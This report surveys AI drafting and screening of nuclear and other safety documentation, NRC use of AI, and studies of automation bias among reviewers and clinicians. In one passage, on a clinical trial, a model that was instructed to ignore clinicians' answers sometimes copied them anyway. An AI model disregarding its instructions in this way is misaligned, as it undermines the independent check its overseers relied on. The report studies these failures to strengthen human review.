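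that is, when even the most similar passage is not very similar. A second model can then judge whether the evidence supports the flagged sentences. Once all the sections exist, a separate scan looks for quantities that have different values in different chapters.

The report has 53 sections. Six concerned systems the reactor lacks, and the model drafted the other 47 in about 90 minutes. It left 201 gap markers in 28 of them. The scan found three conflicts, including two values for the reactor's rated power, one of them from an outdated design limit. A review after the run found four critical factual errors and six unsupported claims about systems the reactor doesn't have. One section described the fuel as highly enriched uranium when the reactor uses low-enriched uranium. The team redrafted nine sections with better instructions and reported that no unsupported claims remained. The team did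 not report how long people spent reading the draft.

The enrichment error arose because the system retrieved NRC guidance for other types of reactor and the model based its draft on that guidance. A sentence can therefore have a genuine citation and still be false for the reactor in question. The similarity test would probably pass such a sentence too, because "highly enriched" and "low-enriched" appear in almost identical sentences. A reviewer who only confirms that the cited passage supports the sentence would miss the error, so the reviewer also has to check whether the passage applies to this plant.

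Mandelli and colleagues accept that no guardrail can stop a model from writing unsupported text. They aim instead to make errors and gaps visible, and argue that a human author might write smoothly around a gap that their system would mark. That is plausible, but they did not compare the draft with one written by people. The markers also cover only topics on the required list, so a hazard that nobody listed gets no marker. The source documents included earlier safety analysis reports for the same reactor, which a team working on a new design would not have.

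### The objections

Graydon and Lehman of NASA object in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025) that the evidence for such uses is missing. They found 14 works on using language models for assurance arguments, the reasoning in a safety case, but only eight tested how well the models did.

Four of the works tested models on facts found in online manuals, such as the elements of a diagram notation. Six tested whether a model could reproduce arguments, or objections to arguments, that people had already written. In one, a model fully matched more than half of the known objections to an argument about the Large Hadron Collider. The examples were small, came from academic papers and may have been in the models' training data. Graydon and Lehman conclude that there is no evidence that the models' ability extends to full safety arguments in any field.

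The nuclear trials are later and use documents of realistic size, but they do little to answer this objection because none of them tested whether an AI-drafted argument was sound. The Idaho chapter was mostly description, Gordian converted an existing analysis, and the university pilot assembled existing facts. Acmena's trial did include AI-drafted arguments, but its favourable result was only the opinion of its engineers.

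Graydon and Lehman also doubt that automating the typing would save much, because the hard part of a safety argument is the thinking. Supervising a machine's draft is a different task from writing one, and nobody knows how well people do it. They suggest comparing AI with cheaper aids, such as a checklist of common weaknesses for human authors.

Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, asks whether some of the effort of writing a safety case is worth keeping. People may produce a good safety case because the struggle taught them how the system works, or despite a struggle with unwieldy paperwork. Only the struggle with paperwork is pure waste. Bloomfield cites a UK nuclear regulatory principle that operators must show they understand the hazards of their site. On this view, a safety case that nobody at the company could have written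 fails its purpose even if every sentence is true.

An engineer who has to argue that the air supply unit's two pressure switches are independent will probably trace how each one senses the pressure and find the shared pipe. If an AI draft already contains a claim of independence with a drawing cited for it, the engineer may check only that the drawing shows two switches. By contrast, little is lost if software compiles the acronyms or the site description.

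Bloomfield does not oppose using AI. He had Gemini Pro translate 285 real safety claims into a simple logical form and back again, and the meaning changed or was lost in 36 of them, about 13%. The translations often dropped qualifiers, which can be very important in a safety claim. He also asked ChatGPT and Gemini to find weaknesses in a project's safety claims. The exchange helped his understanding, but the models identified only the general type of the weakness he considered most important. He warns that the process is somewhat addictive and can displace thinking.

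Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) take the objection furthest. In *Fission for Algorithms*, a report from the AI Now Institute, they call generative AI "not fit for purpose" in nuclear licensing, a position that would keep it out of permitting altogether. They argue that licensing exists so that the people responsible for a plant understand and control its risks, and that the documents are only a means to that end. They also fear that giving AI companies sensitive design data could help spread nuclear weapons, and that attackers could manipulate the models.

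Guerra and Khlaaf's argument about understanding is stronger than their evidence about accuracy. They cite a test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions correctly, but those models answered without reference documents, whereas the nuclear tools draft from supplied documents. They also expect that thorough checking would make drafting with AI take longer than writing without it, citing a study in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools from early 2025. That study shows that AI tools can slow work they were expected to speed up, but not that this will happen in licensing.

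### The replies, and what better models would change

The builders mainly reply that people still make the judgements. The Department of Energy says that experts design the process, AI speeds it up and experts validate the result. Parasoft, a software tool vendor with a commercial interest in the answer, responds to the NASA survey that models can draft this kind of document if users restrict them to verifiable sources. Both replies assume that experts will catch the errors left in the draft, but Graydon and Lehman say nobody has measured whether they do.

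DOE also told Nuclear News that gaps in Gordian's output reflected gaps in the preliminary documents it worked from. That is a fair explanation for missing values, since no model could supply a shutdown margin that nobody has calculated, but it does not account for the confusion between limits and ranges.

Better models would resolve much of the complaint about accuracy. The newer models in the Idaho trial already gave the correct leak rate, and a model that can read tables and keep track of a long document should refer to the wrong reactor less often and repeat itself less. Some errors will remain, and they will probably resemble the question of the four channels more than the 600 megawatts, so finding them will take more knowledge of the plant.

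The security objection depends on where the model runs and who can see the data. Idaho National Laboratory used GPT-4o because it ran its trial in a government cloud where only older models were approved. The Everstar trial used openly available documents, and DOE accepts that real ones would need a secure environment. A project with sensitive data may therefore have to use a weaker model than the published results suggest.

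An experiment would do more than a new model to settle the questions about cost and supervision. Two groups of experts could work from the same sources, one starting with an AI draft and the other with a blank template. Researchers would time both groups, including the time spent checking, and independent assessors would count the remaining errors and omissions. LOTUS, another reactor test bed, would be a good place to try this because Idaho National Laboratory plans to use its tool there next.

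Bloomfield's objection gets stronger as models improve, because a better draft leaves the engineer with less reason to work anything out. A project can answer it by having AI assemble the descriptions while engineers write the arguments for independence, adequacy and acceptable risk themselves. This gives up part of the saving, and the line between description and argument needs care, since the analysts in Idaho found unclear system boundaries in a chapter that was supposed to be only descriptive.

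## Using AI to screen a submission before human review

AI can screen documents that engineers or other AI systems have written. Whether screening makes the system under review safer depends on how many faults the AI finds and how the reviewer treats the passages the AI does not flag.

### How a screen works

Suppose an assessor receives the safety case for the air supply unit. The screening software first splits it into items it can check one at a time, usually claims or requirements. One claim might be that the trip stops the compressor at 11 bar even if one switch has failed. Splitting can separate a claim from its context. If the next paragraph limits this claim to switches tested within the past year, the software may check the claim without that condition.

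The software then pairs each claim with the evidence that should support it or the rule it should meet, such as a test report, a row of the FMEA or a clause of a standard. It can follow the author's references or search the whole file. Following the references is quicker, but the software will miss a maintenance report that contradicts the claim if the author did not cite it.

For each pair, a language model receives both texts and a question, such as whether the report shows that either switch alone stops the compressor. The model outputs yes, partly or no, with a reason. The software flags every "partly" or "no" and ranks the flags, preferably by how much harm the fault could do rather than by the model's confidence, since a model can assign high confidence to trivial faults. The reviewer gets the ranked list with the relevant passages for each flag and decides which faults are real.

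Some checks don't need a language model. A short program can list every claim without attached evidence and every duplicate label, and it will produce the same complete list each time.

### What a screen catches and what it leaves

Recall and precision apply to screening as they do to drafting, but in screening they are measured against real defects instead of an expert's worksheet. Screening also needs a third measure, the residual defect rate, which is the share of unflagged items that are defective. This measure matters most to the person who signs the review, because the unflagged items may get no further review.

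In an example with invented figures, a submission has 400 claims, of which 20 are defective. The AI catches 80% of the defective claims (its recall) and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 16 | 38 | 54 |
| Not flagged | 4 | 342 | 346 |
| Total | 20 | 380 | 400 |

The precision is 16/54, or 30%, so the reviewer dismisses about two flags for each real defect. The residual defect rate is 4/346, or 1.2%, compared with 5% before screening. In general, if a share $d$ of the claims is defective, the recall is $r$ and the AI wrongly flags a share $f$ of the sound claims, then

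$$\text{residual defect rate} = \frac{d(1-r)}{d(1-r)+(1-d)(1-f)}.$$

Accuracy is as poor a guide here as it was for the automotive risk ratings. This AI judges 358 of the 400 claims correctly, or 89.5%. A program that never flagged anything would judge 380 correctly, or 95%, but would catch no defects. For the same reason, Acmena's accuracy figure for judging coverage is hard to interpret without knowing how many requirements lacked coverage.

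Precision also falls as submissions contain fewer defects. If 4 of the 400 claims were defective, the same AI would raise about 43 flags, and on average only three would be real. A reviewer who has dismissed a dozen false flags in a row may read the next one less carefully.

On a real project, nobody knows how many defects a submission contains, so the project can estimate recall only by planting errors or by using an old submission whose faults people have already found.

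### What tests of AI screening have found

In *LLM-based Coverage Analysis of Tests and Requirements*, Mariotti, Sarti and colleagues at the train maker Alstom tested whether a language model could check one part of a submission, the coverage of requirements by tests, on rail signalling projects. They paired every requirement with every test and asked the model whether the test covered the requirement totally, partially or not at all. The first project had 66 requirements and 34 tests, which made 2,244 questions. For the correct answers, they used the project's table linking each requirement to the tests that verify it, which engineers had already validated. It contained 178 links.

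The miss rate of about 5% that Mariotti and colleagues report is a share of all 2,244 pairs, most of which are unrelated. The model found about 66 of the 178 links, a recall of 37%, and about 42% of the links it proposed were in the table (its precision). A program that always answered "not at all" would have missed only 8% by the paper's measure and been 92% accurate, compared with 91% for the model. Mariotti and colleagues set recall and precision aside because so many pairs are unrelated, but the pairs that the model correctly rejects count towards the 5% figure and not towards either of those measures.

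Adding examples to the prompt raised recall to about 60%, but it also raised the number of links not in the table from about 90 to 400 and made each run take roughly four times as long. On four other projects, recall ranged from 57% to 76%. The number of links found was steady across ten runs on the first project, at 63 to 73 per run.

If an engineer used this tool to check an existing table, it would flag about 112 of the 178 links, all of which colleagues had already accepted. The study can't show how many wrong links the tool would catch, because nobody deliberately added any. It also treats the validated tables as correct, although, according to the paper, the peer review behind such tables can lead to systematic errors. Some of the 90 extra links may be real links that the engineers overlooked.

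Safety arguments are harder to score because there is seldom an agreed list of their faults. In *LLMs as Judges*, Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) had four models review four published arguments that a system is safe or secure. The arguments used Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram in which claims, called goals, branch down to the evidence for them. The researchers turned each diagram into text and asked the models to review it against four criteria from the GSN standard: whether a reader can follow the links, whether the structure is correct, whether the wording is complete and clear, and whether the argument stands up to criticism. With three prompt styles and five runs of each, they collected 960 reviews.

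One researcher rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful it was. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 when the prompt included step-by-step instructions and a worked example. These ratings measure how good a review seems to a reader, so they can't be converted into recall. The models also scored the arguments, and agreed with one another about as often as they would by chance (Fleiss' kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance). Which arguments look weak therefore depends a good deal on the model a project uses.

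In the argument for an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient, two goals had the same label, G3. The unsupported one claimed that the design dealt with the risk of too large a dose, and the supported one made the same claim about too small a dose. In the reviews that the paper quotes, DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged the unsupported goal, but Gemini 2.0 Flash flagged both. All four models missed some unsupported goals and some duplicate labels, which a short program finds every time. They also flagged supporting documents as a problem when the researchers had no copies to give them. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes, though they still can't check evidence they aren't given.

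Another kind of screening looks for objections, which safety engineers call defeaters, to a claim. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) ran the Large Hadron Collider test that the NASA survey mentions. They gave GPT-3.5, a model that is now very old, one claim at a time. Sixty-one claims were about the system that protects the collider from its own beams, and six were about whether a small drone has enough battery for its mission. People had already written 123 objections to these claims. The model missed fewer than 15% of them, partly matched over a third, and fully matched the rest.

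The model tended to miss objections to a claim's unstated assumptions. One collider claim relied on the system detecting the loss of a 10 MHz signal. The human analysts had questioned whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one could be mistaken for it, but the model had not. The claim that the air supply unit's trip acts at 11 bar also has an unstated assumption, that the switches sense the pressure in the reservoir, which is false if the pipe is blocked.

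GPT-3.5 also produced five reasonable objections that the drone's analysts had overlooked. In one, the drone drains its battery dodging attacks by birds, which do happen. Other suggestions, such as budget constraints, were far-fetched. Gohar and Lutz don't report what share of the suggestions was useful, so it's unclear how long a reviewer would spend sorting them. An objection is also only a question, which the safety case may answer elsewhere.

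### What the reviewer should read

None of these tests measured recall on the real faults in a complete submission, so the 80% and 10% in the worked example are assumptions. They are still good enough to compare three rules for the reviewer: read only the flagged claims, read the flagged claims and a sample of the others, or read everything.

A reviewer who checks only the flagged claims reads 54 instead of 400, but misses four defects even if they judge every flagged claim correctly.

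A random sample of the unflagged claims tests how well the screen worked. The difficulty is that defects are now so rare that a small sample will often contain none. The chance that a sample of $n$ claims misses all four is

$$\binom{342}{n} \bigg/ \binom{346}{n}.$$

To bring this down to 5%, the reviewer has to read 182 of the 346 claims. A sample of 50 has only a 47% chance of containing a defect. If the reviewer reads 50 claims and finds no defects, the 346 could still contain as many as 18 at 95% confidence. That is about 5%, the same as the rate before screening, so a clean sample of 50 is not evidence that the screen removed anything.

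A sample that turns up one defect can also miss others. A sample of 182 contains two of the four defects on average, and all four only 8% of the time. A project should therefore decide in advance what to do if the sample turns up a defect. The safest response is to read the remaining claims too, but a sample of 182 would make that necessary 95% of the time, and the screen would then have saved no reading.

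Reviewers also miss defects, so the last column of the next table gives the average result for a reviewer who notices 70% of the defects in the claims they read.

| What the reviewer reads | Claims read | Defects left by a perfect reviewer | Defects left by a reviewer who notices 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged claims only | 54 | 4 | 8.8 |
| Flagged claims and 50 others | 104 | 3.4 | 8.4 |
| Flagged claims and 182 others | 236 | 1.9 | 7.3 |
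| Everything once | 400 | 0 | 6.0 |
| Everything once, then the remaining flagged claims again | 400, and about 40 of them twice | 0 | 2.6 |

Without AI, the 70% reviewer would read all 400 claims and miss six defects. When the same person reads only the claims flagged by the AI, almost nine defects remain. Used this way, the AI weakens the review because the reviewer can catch only the defects it has flagged.

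A reviewer who reads only the flagged claims could find as many defects as one who reads everything, by paying more attention to each claim. If the reviewer normally notices a share $h$ of defects and the AI's recall is $r$, the reviewer would have to notice a share $h/r$ of the defects in the flagged claims. Here that is 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%. This is conceivable, since the reviewer has over seven times as long for each claim and a stated reason to doubt it. But if $h$ is greater than $r$, the required share is more than 100% and no amount of attention is enough.

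Screening adds a second check only when the reviewer reads everything anyway and then goes back to the flagged claims they had accepted. In the last row of the table, a defect survives only if the reviewer overlooks it and then either the AI misses it too or the reviewer wrongly dismisses the flag. This takes longer than reviewing without AI. The figure of 2.6 assumes the AI and the reviewer tend to miss different defects. If both overlook the same unstated assumption, they fail together, like the two pressure switches on the blocked pipe. The figure also assumes the reviewer reads unflagged claims as carefully as they would without the AI, which is doubtful.

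A project that can't have everything read might have the reviewer read every claim about functions whose failure could kill someone, whether or not the AI flagged it, and a random sample of the rest. The four missed defects would then matter less on average, though the number missed outside the critical functions would still depend largely on the AI's recall there.

### How the US nuclear regulator uses AI in reviews

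The NRC has begun to use AI on the applications it receives. Its main tool is SimplifAI, an internal chatbot it launched in August 2025. According to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026), SimplifAI runs on an OpenAI model and answers from NRC documents rather than the web. In January 2026, the NRC's *How We Are Using AI* listed four uses of AI, two of them deployed, and ruled out AI as a substitute for professional judgment.

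The most detailed account concerns power uprates, in which an operator asks for permission to run a reactor at higher power. Each review covers about 120 technical areas, and the NRC aims to finish in under 12 months. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, Nakanishi describes two versions of SimplifAI for this work, with selected documents and ready-made prompts. One version, for project managers, checks that an application addresses each required element. This helps with the acceptance review, the early check on whether the application is complete enough to examine in detail. It can also sort the technical sections into three bins under a graded approach, in which some sections get a closer review than others, and give the criterion behind each choice.

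An error matters much less in the completeness check than in the sorting. If the AI overlooks a missing element, the specialists will probably notice it during the detailed review, so the AI is an extra check. If the AI puts a difficult section in the wrong bin and the project manager doesn't notice, that section gets less human reading than it otherwise would.

The version for technical reviewers compares an application with earlier ones and checks it against questions the NRC asked past applicants. Staff were still testing its prompts on current applications when Nakanishi described it. Past questions are a useful checklist for an uprate, because many plants have had one, but they can't cover problems no earlier reviewer thought of. NRC staff are also piloting the agency's own AI tool on an application for a new enrichment facility, where there is much less precedent.

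In June 2026 the NRC's chief data officer, Basia Sall, said that AI was shortening licensing reviews. Graham (2026) puts the saving at months in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to AI, because the NRC has also introduced graded reviews and other faster procedures. A time saving also doesn't show whether reviewers still find as many faults. Flanders's *FY26 Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* promises performance indicators but does not yet set any. FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes* reports that the chief AI officer, Caroline Carusone, later described success as less administrative work and faster access to information, without loss of quality or independence. The NRC could measure quality by giving some applications a full human review without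 AI and comparing the faults found with those from AI-assisted review.

Some researchers want AI to take over part of the exchange between the NRC and applicants. In *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) analysed more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications and found no blocking issue in 95% of the interactions. Dave proposes that AI agents act as go-betweens to settle these interactions, and claims that a review could take 15 months and cost $28 million, compared with seven years and $500 million for NuScale. But the 95% is known only in hindsight, and the agents would have to recognise the other 5% before anyone had answered the question. The worked example happens to use the same 5% as its defect rate, and an AI with 80% recall missed one defect in five there.

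Staffing may determine which reading rule the NRC follows. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that the agency had lost its most experienced people, and senators there raised the possibility of "skipped steps", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more full-time staff. The NRC says it remains committed to independent review, and Carusone wants staff to learn how to challenge AI output. But with fewer experienced reviewers, the NRC could end up reading mainly what the AI flags without ever having chosen to.

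## What starting from an AI result does to reviewers

The arithmetic for screening depends on reviewers reading unflagged claims as carefully as they would without AI. Experiments in aviation and medicine suggest that they often don't. People who start from a machine's result tend to miss problems the machine missed (omission errors) and to accept what it got wrong (commission errors). Psychologists call this automation bias.

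In early work, Linda Skitka and her colleagues had students carry out simulated aviation monitoring tasks with a computer that sometimes gave wrong advice. They concluded, in a passage quoted in *Black Box Warning*, that automated cues seem to make people less likely to look for other information or to think hard about what they have. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey brought together studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguished complacency (relying on the machine) from bias (adopting its advice without checking) and explained both by how people divide their attention. If they are right, even a conscientious reviewer with a lot to read is at risk of automation bias.

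### Missing what the machine missed

Mammogram reading closely parallels document review. The reader examines a fixed record and decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas that might be cancer, so an unmarked mammogram is like an unflagged claim.

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) gave 20 British readers the mammograms of 60 patients, along with the CAD output. Thirty of the patients had cancer, and the researchers chose the cases so that CAD had missed 20 of these cancers. It made no marks on nine of the 20 and marked only the wrong places on the other 11. Another 19 readers then judged the same mammograms without CAD.

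| Patients | Correct decisions with CAD | Correct decisions without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| 10 with cancer, marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 with cancer, marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 with cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 without cancer, some marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 without cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

Overall, the readers with CAD recalled 52% of the cancers and the readers without it recalled 68%. The gap was widest for cancers that CAD had not marked. The absence of marks apparently also reassured readers, rightly, about healthy patients.

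Some of the cancers may have been invisible on the films, so Alberdi and colleagues repeated the comparison without six that looked undetectable even to experienced readers who knew where they were. Readers with CAD made the right decision on 33% of the remaining unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. They also tested the software on cases it handled unusually badly. The readers with CAD had used it in an earlier trial, where it missed about 30% of the cancers, and nobody told them that it would now miss two-thirds. RAMS reviewers could face a similar hidden drop in quality if a usually reliable tool works from a badly scanned drawing.

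Some readers did not notice the drop. Only ten filled in the questionnaire afterwards, but four of them thought CAD had missed the same share of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful than in the earlier trial because fewer marks seemed distracting.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may have searched unmarked images less thoroughly, or they may have seen something ambiguous and dismissed it because it was unmarked. Similarly, a reviewer of the air supply unit might never look at the sensing pipe, or might notice that both switches use it and assume that this doesn't matter because the AI did not flag it.

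An average can hide this kind of harm. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, re-analysed the earlier trial, in which 50 readers judged 180 mammograms both with and without CAD and the original researchers found no significant difference. They measured each reader's skill $s$ as the share of cancers the reader recalled minus the share of healthy patients the reader wrongly recalled. They measured the difficulty $d$ of each cancer as the share of readers who missed it without CAD. They then modelled the probability $p$ that a reader would recall a cancer in each condition, and took the effect of CAD to be

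$$\text{effect}(d,s) = p_{\text{with}}(d,s) - p_{\text{without}}(d,s).$$

For the 44 less skilled readers, CAD raised the probability of detection by 0.016 on the 45 easier cancers, which is less than one extra cancer found per reader. For the six most skilled, it lowered the probability by 0.145 on the 15 harder cancers, which is about two more missed per reader. Povyakalo and colleagues drew the lines between the groups after looking at the data, so someone needs to replicate the result. If it holds in RAMS, it matters a great deal, because projects rely on their most experienced reviewers to find the hazards that others miss.

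In the screening example, such an effect could leave more defects than reviewing without AI. The example had 20 defective claims, four of them unflagged, and a reviewer who normally notices 70% of defects. Suppose the reviewer notices only 43% of the unflagged defects, the same proportional drop as from 54% to 33%. If the reviewer reads all 400 claims once with the flags visible, about 7.1 defects remain, compared with six without AI. To match the result without AI, the reviewer would have to notice 77% of the flagged defects instead of 70%. If the reviewer also rechecks the flagged claims they had accepted, about 3.7 defects remain, which is more than the earlier figure of 2.6 but still fewer than without AI.

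### Accepting what the machine got wrong

Experiments on commission errors have found even larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale. They saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but the system was simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

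Experience therefore gave some protection against wrong suggestions, whereas in the analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues the most skilled readers' performance fell the most. The two results are compatible because an expert can recognise a wrong rating but has nothing to disagree with when a mark is missing.

Physicians who use language models make commission errors too. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. The 44 participants had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while the others scored 84.9%. After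 statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the three flawed cases was about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who did was probably larger.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated diagnosis study that did make that comparison, and wrong AI recommendations pushed the accuracy of its 223 healthcare professionals significantly below its normal level. *Black Box Warning* also cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, a disturbance of heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter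 of cases, and a tenth of cases led to unnecessary drugs.

Citations can make wrong advice more persuasive, which matters for RAMS because some drafting tools cite a source for every claim. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology answer 16 questions each, first on their own. The physicians then saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

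In 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. When physicians thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomize citation quality, so harder questions may explain part of the gap. Still, the pattern raises the concern that reviewers may accept errors like the Idaho State University report's wrong fuel enrichment, which was based on a genuine source about other reactors.

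### Checking the page instead of looking beyond it

A reviewer can avoid both kinds of error on the items in a draft and still spend too little time on what the draft leaves out. *The Competence Shadow* argues that this is likely, because checking has a definite end and produces visible progress, while searching for missing hazards is open-ended and may turn up nothing. The paper estimates that engineers who start from an AI draft spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking it. Nobody measured this, and none of the experiments above recorded how people divided their time.

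The concern is reasonable even for a reviewer with no bias. A longer draft may look more complete, but checking it leaves less time to look for missing scenarios. A reviewer who has 12 hours for the 200-row HAZOP draft and needs ten to check it has two left for that search. At the same pace, a 60-row draft would take three hours to check and leave nine.

*The Competence Shadow* also suggests that engineers will doubt a hazard they thought of themselves if the AI did not list it, because the AI seems to have processed far more analyses than any one person. Chanda and colleagues' results offer some indirect support, since the physicians gave up a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where the AI was wrong. But the physicians had to settle on one answer, while an engineer can add a row to an FMEA without deleting anything, so engineers should feel less pressure to defer to the AI.

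### Losing skill, or the time to use it

To test for skill loss, researchers would need to measure how well the same people work without AI before and after months of using it. The language-model trials here measured performance in short exercises, so they can't show whether the participants' skills declined.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites recent related work on learning among people who used language models for knowledge work. Fluent assistance gave them a strong sense of understanding but the least actual learning. This fits Bloomfield's argument that the struggle of writing a safety case can teach people how the system works. If the same happens in RAMS, junior engineers are most at risk, because they have traditionally learned a system by filling in its FMEA. Experienced engineers who stop writing analyses may forget some of what they know, but they start with knowledge that junior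 engineers have yet to gain.

A project can lose review time much faster than it loses skill. *The Competence Shadow* warns that managers who see a draft appear in minutes will shorten the schedule for the whole analysis. Medical trials give them little reason to. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had a language model with physicians who had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives their average times as 519 seconds a case with the model and 565 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In a later trial by the same group on patient management, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer. AI saves more time when there are 200 pages to type, but the thinking in these short tasks took physicians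 about as long with AI as without it.

### Whether people and AI do better together

AI can improve people's work despite automation bias. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but the combination did worse than the better of the two, the person or the AI, working alone.

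*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update of that work, has 1,955 results comparing people assisted by AI with people working alone. Assisted people did better by an average of 0.53 standard deviations, which puts the average assisted person ahead of about 70% of unassisted people. Only 171 results also tested the AI alone. In these, people with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations, somewhat more than the 0.23 found in 2024. Results varied widely, and over 90% of the variation came from real differences between experiments rather than chance, so the averages are a weak guide to any one task.

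The trial by Goh and colleagues clearly shows the shortfall. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 physicians had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points more than the physicians without it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues used the same cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the clinician's and criticise both. The 70 clinicians scored 82% to 85% with it and 75% without AI. AI alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the assisted clinicians' scores. Everett and colleagues credit the improvement to how the clinicians and the AI worked together, but their participants were also more used to AI. Only 8% had never used a generative model, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

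In medicine, these results raise the question of what the human adds. That question does not yet arise in RAMS, because AI drafts of a HAZOP or STPA have not been good enough alone to serve as the standard to beat. It is more useful for a project to compare engineers who start from an AI draft with engineers who work without AI, and the outcome depends on the task. *The Competence Shadow* cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI assistance lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks outside the AI's capabilities. For an air supply unit, listing the parts from a drawing is probably within a current model's capabilities. Recognising that a shared pipe defeats both switches may not be, and the reviewer cannot see from the draft which tasks were beyond the model.

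### Which countermeasures worked

*Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on wrong AI advice when they have to decide before seeing it. In laboratory searches for rare cancers, people who searched an image before seeing the computer's marks missed fewer targets overall, with no increase in false alarms. Deciding first is the best-supported protection against omission errors, but it is only partial. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the physicians committed to an answer first, yet they still abandoned about a third of their right answers when the AI gave a wrong one.

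Everett and colleagues compared clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first with clinicians who gave their own first. The AI-first group scored 85% and the other group 82%, a difference that was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. But the researchers planted no errors in the AI's analysis, and this AI was usually right, so following it usually helped. The result is therefore weak evidence about reviewing the work of an AI that misses important items.

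The trial also found that clinicians' answers could influence the AI system's answers. Clinicians who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In 48% of a sample of those cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses then appeared in the AI's list, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The model had been instructed to ignore the clinician's answers but sometimes failed to. An AI system that receives a reviewer's hazard list along with the drawings may likewise repeat the list instead of testing it, so it should receive only the drawings for its first analysis.

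The software or the procedure has to hold back the AI result until the reviewer has recorded an answer, because telling people to look first is not enough. In Alberdi and colleagues' study, readers were told to read the films in the normal way before they looked at the computer-aided detection output, but the printout was available throughout.

In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, telling people about the drawbacks or benefits of CAD beforehand had no effect. A stronger warning with instructions reduced over-reliance, and did so again when cancers were rarer. Physicians in the Pakistan trial were still vulnerable to planted errors after 20 hours of training, although the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

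Warnings about individual items also look promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The researchers tested the cues together, so it's unclear which helped. In RAMS review, a traffic light could draw attention to a doubtful row, but not to a row that the AI left out.

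AI explanations have a poor record of protecting reviewers from AI errors. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that physicians often failed to improve their answers, or made them worse, after a model gave a biased response. Showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. *AI Consilium* cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians agree more with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors.

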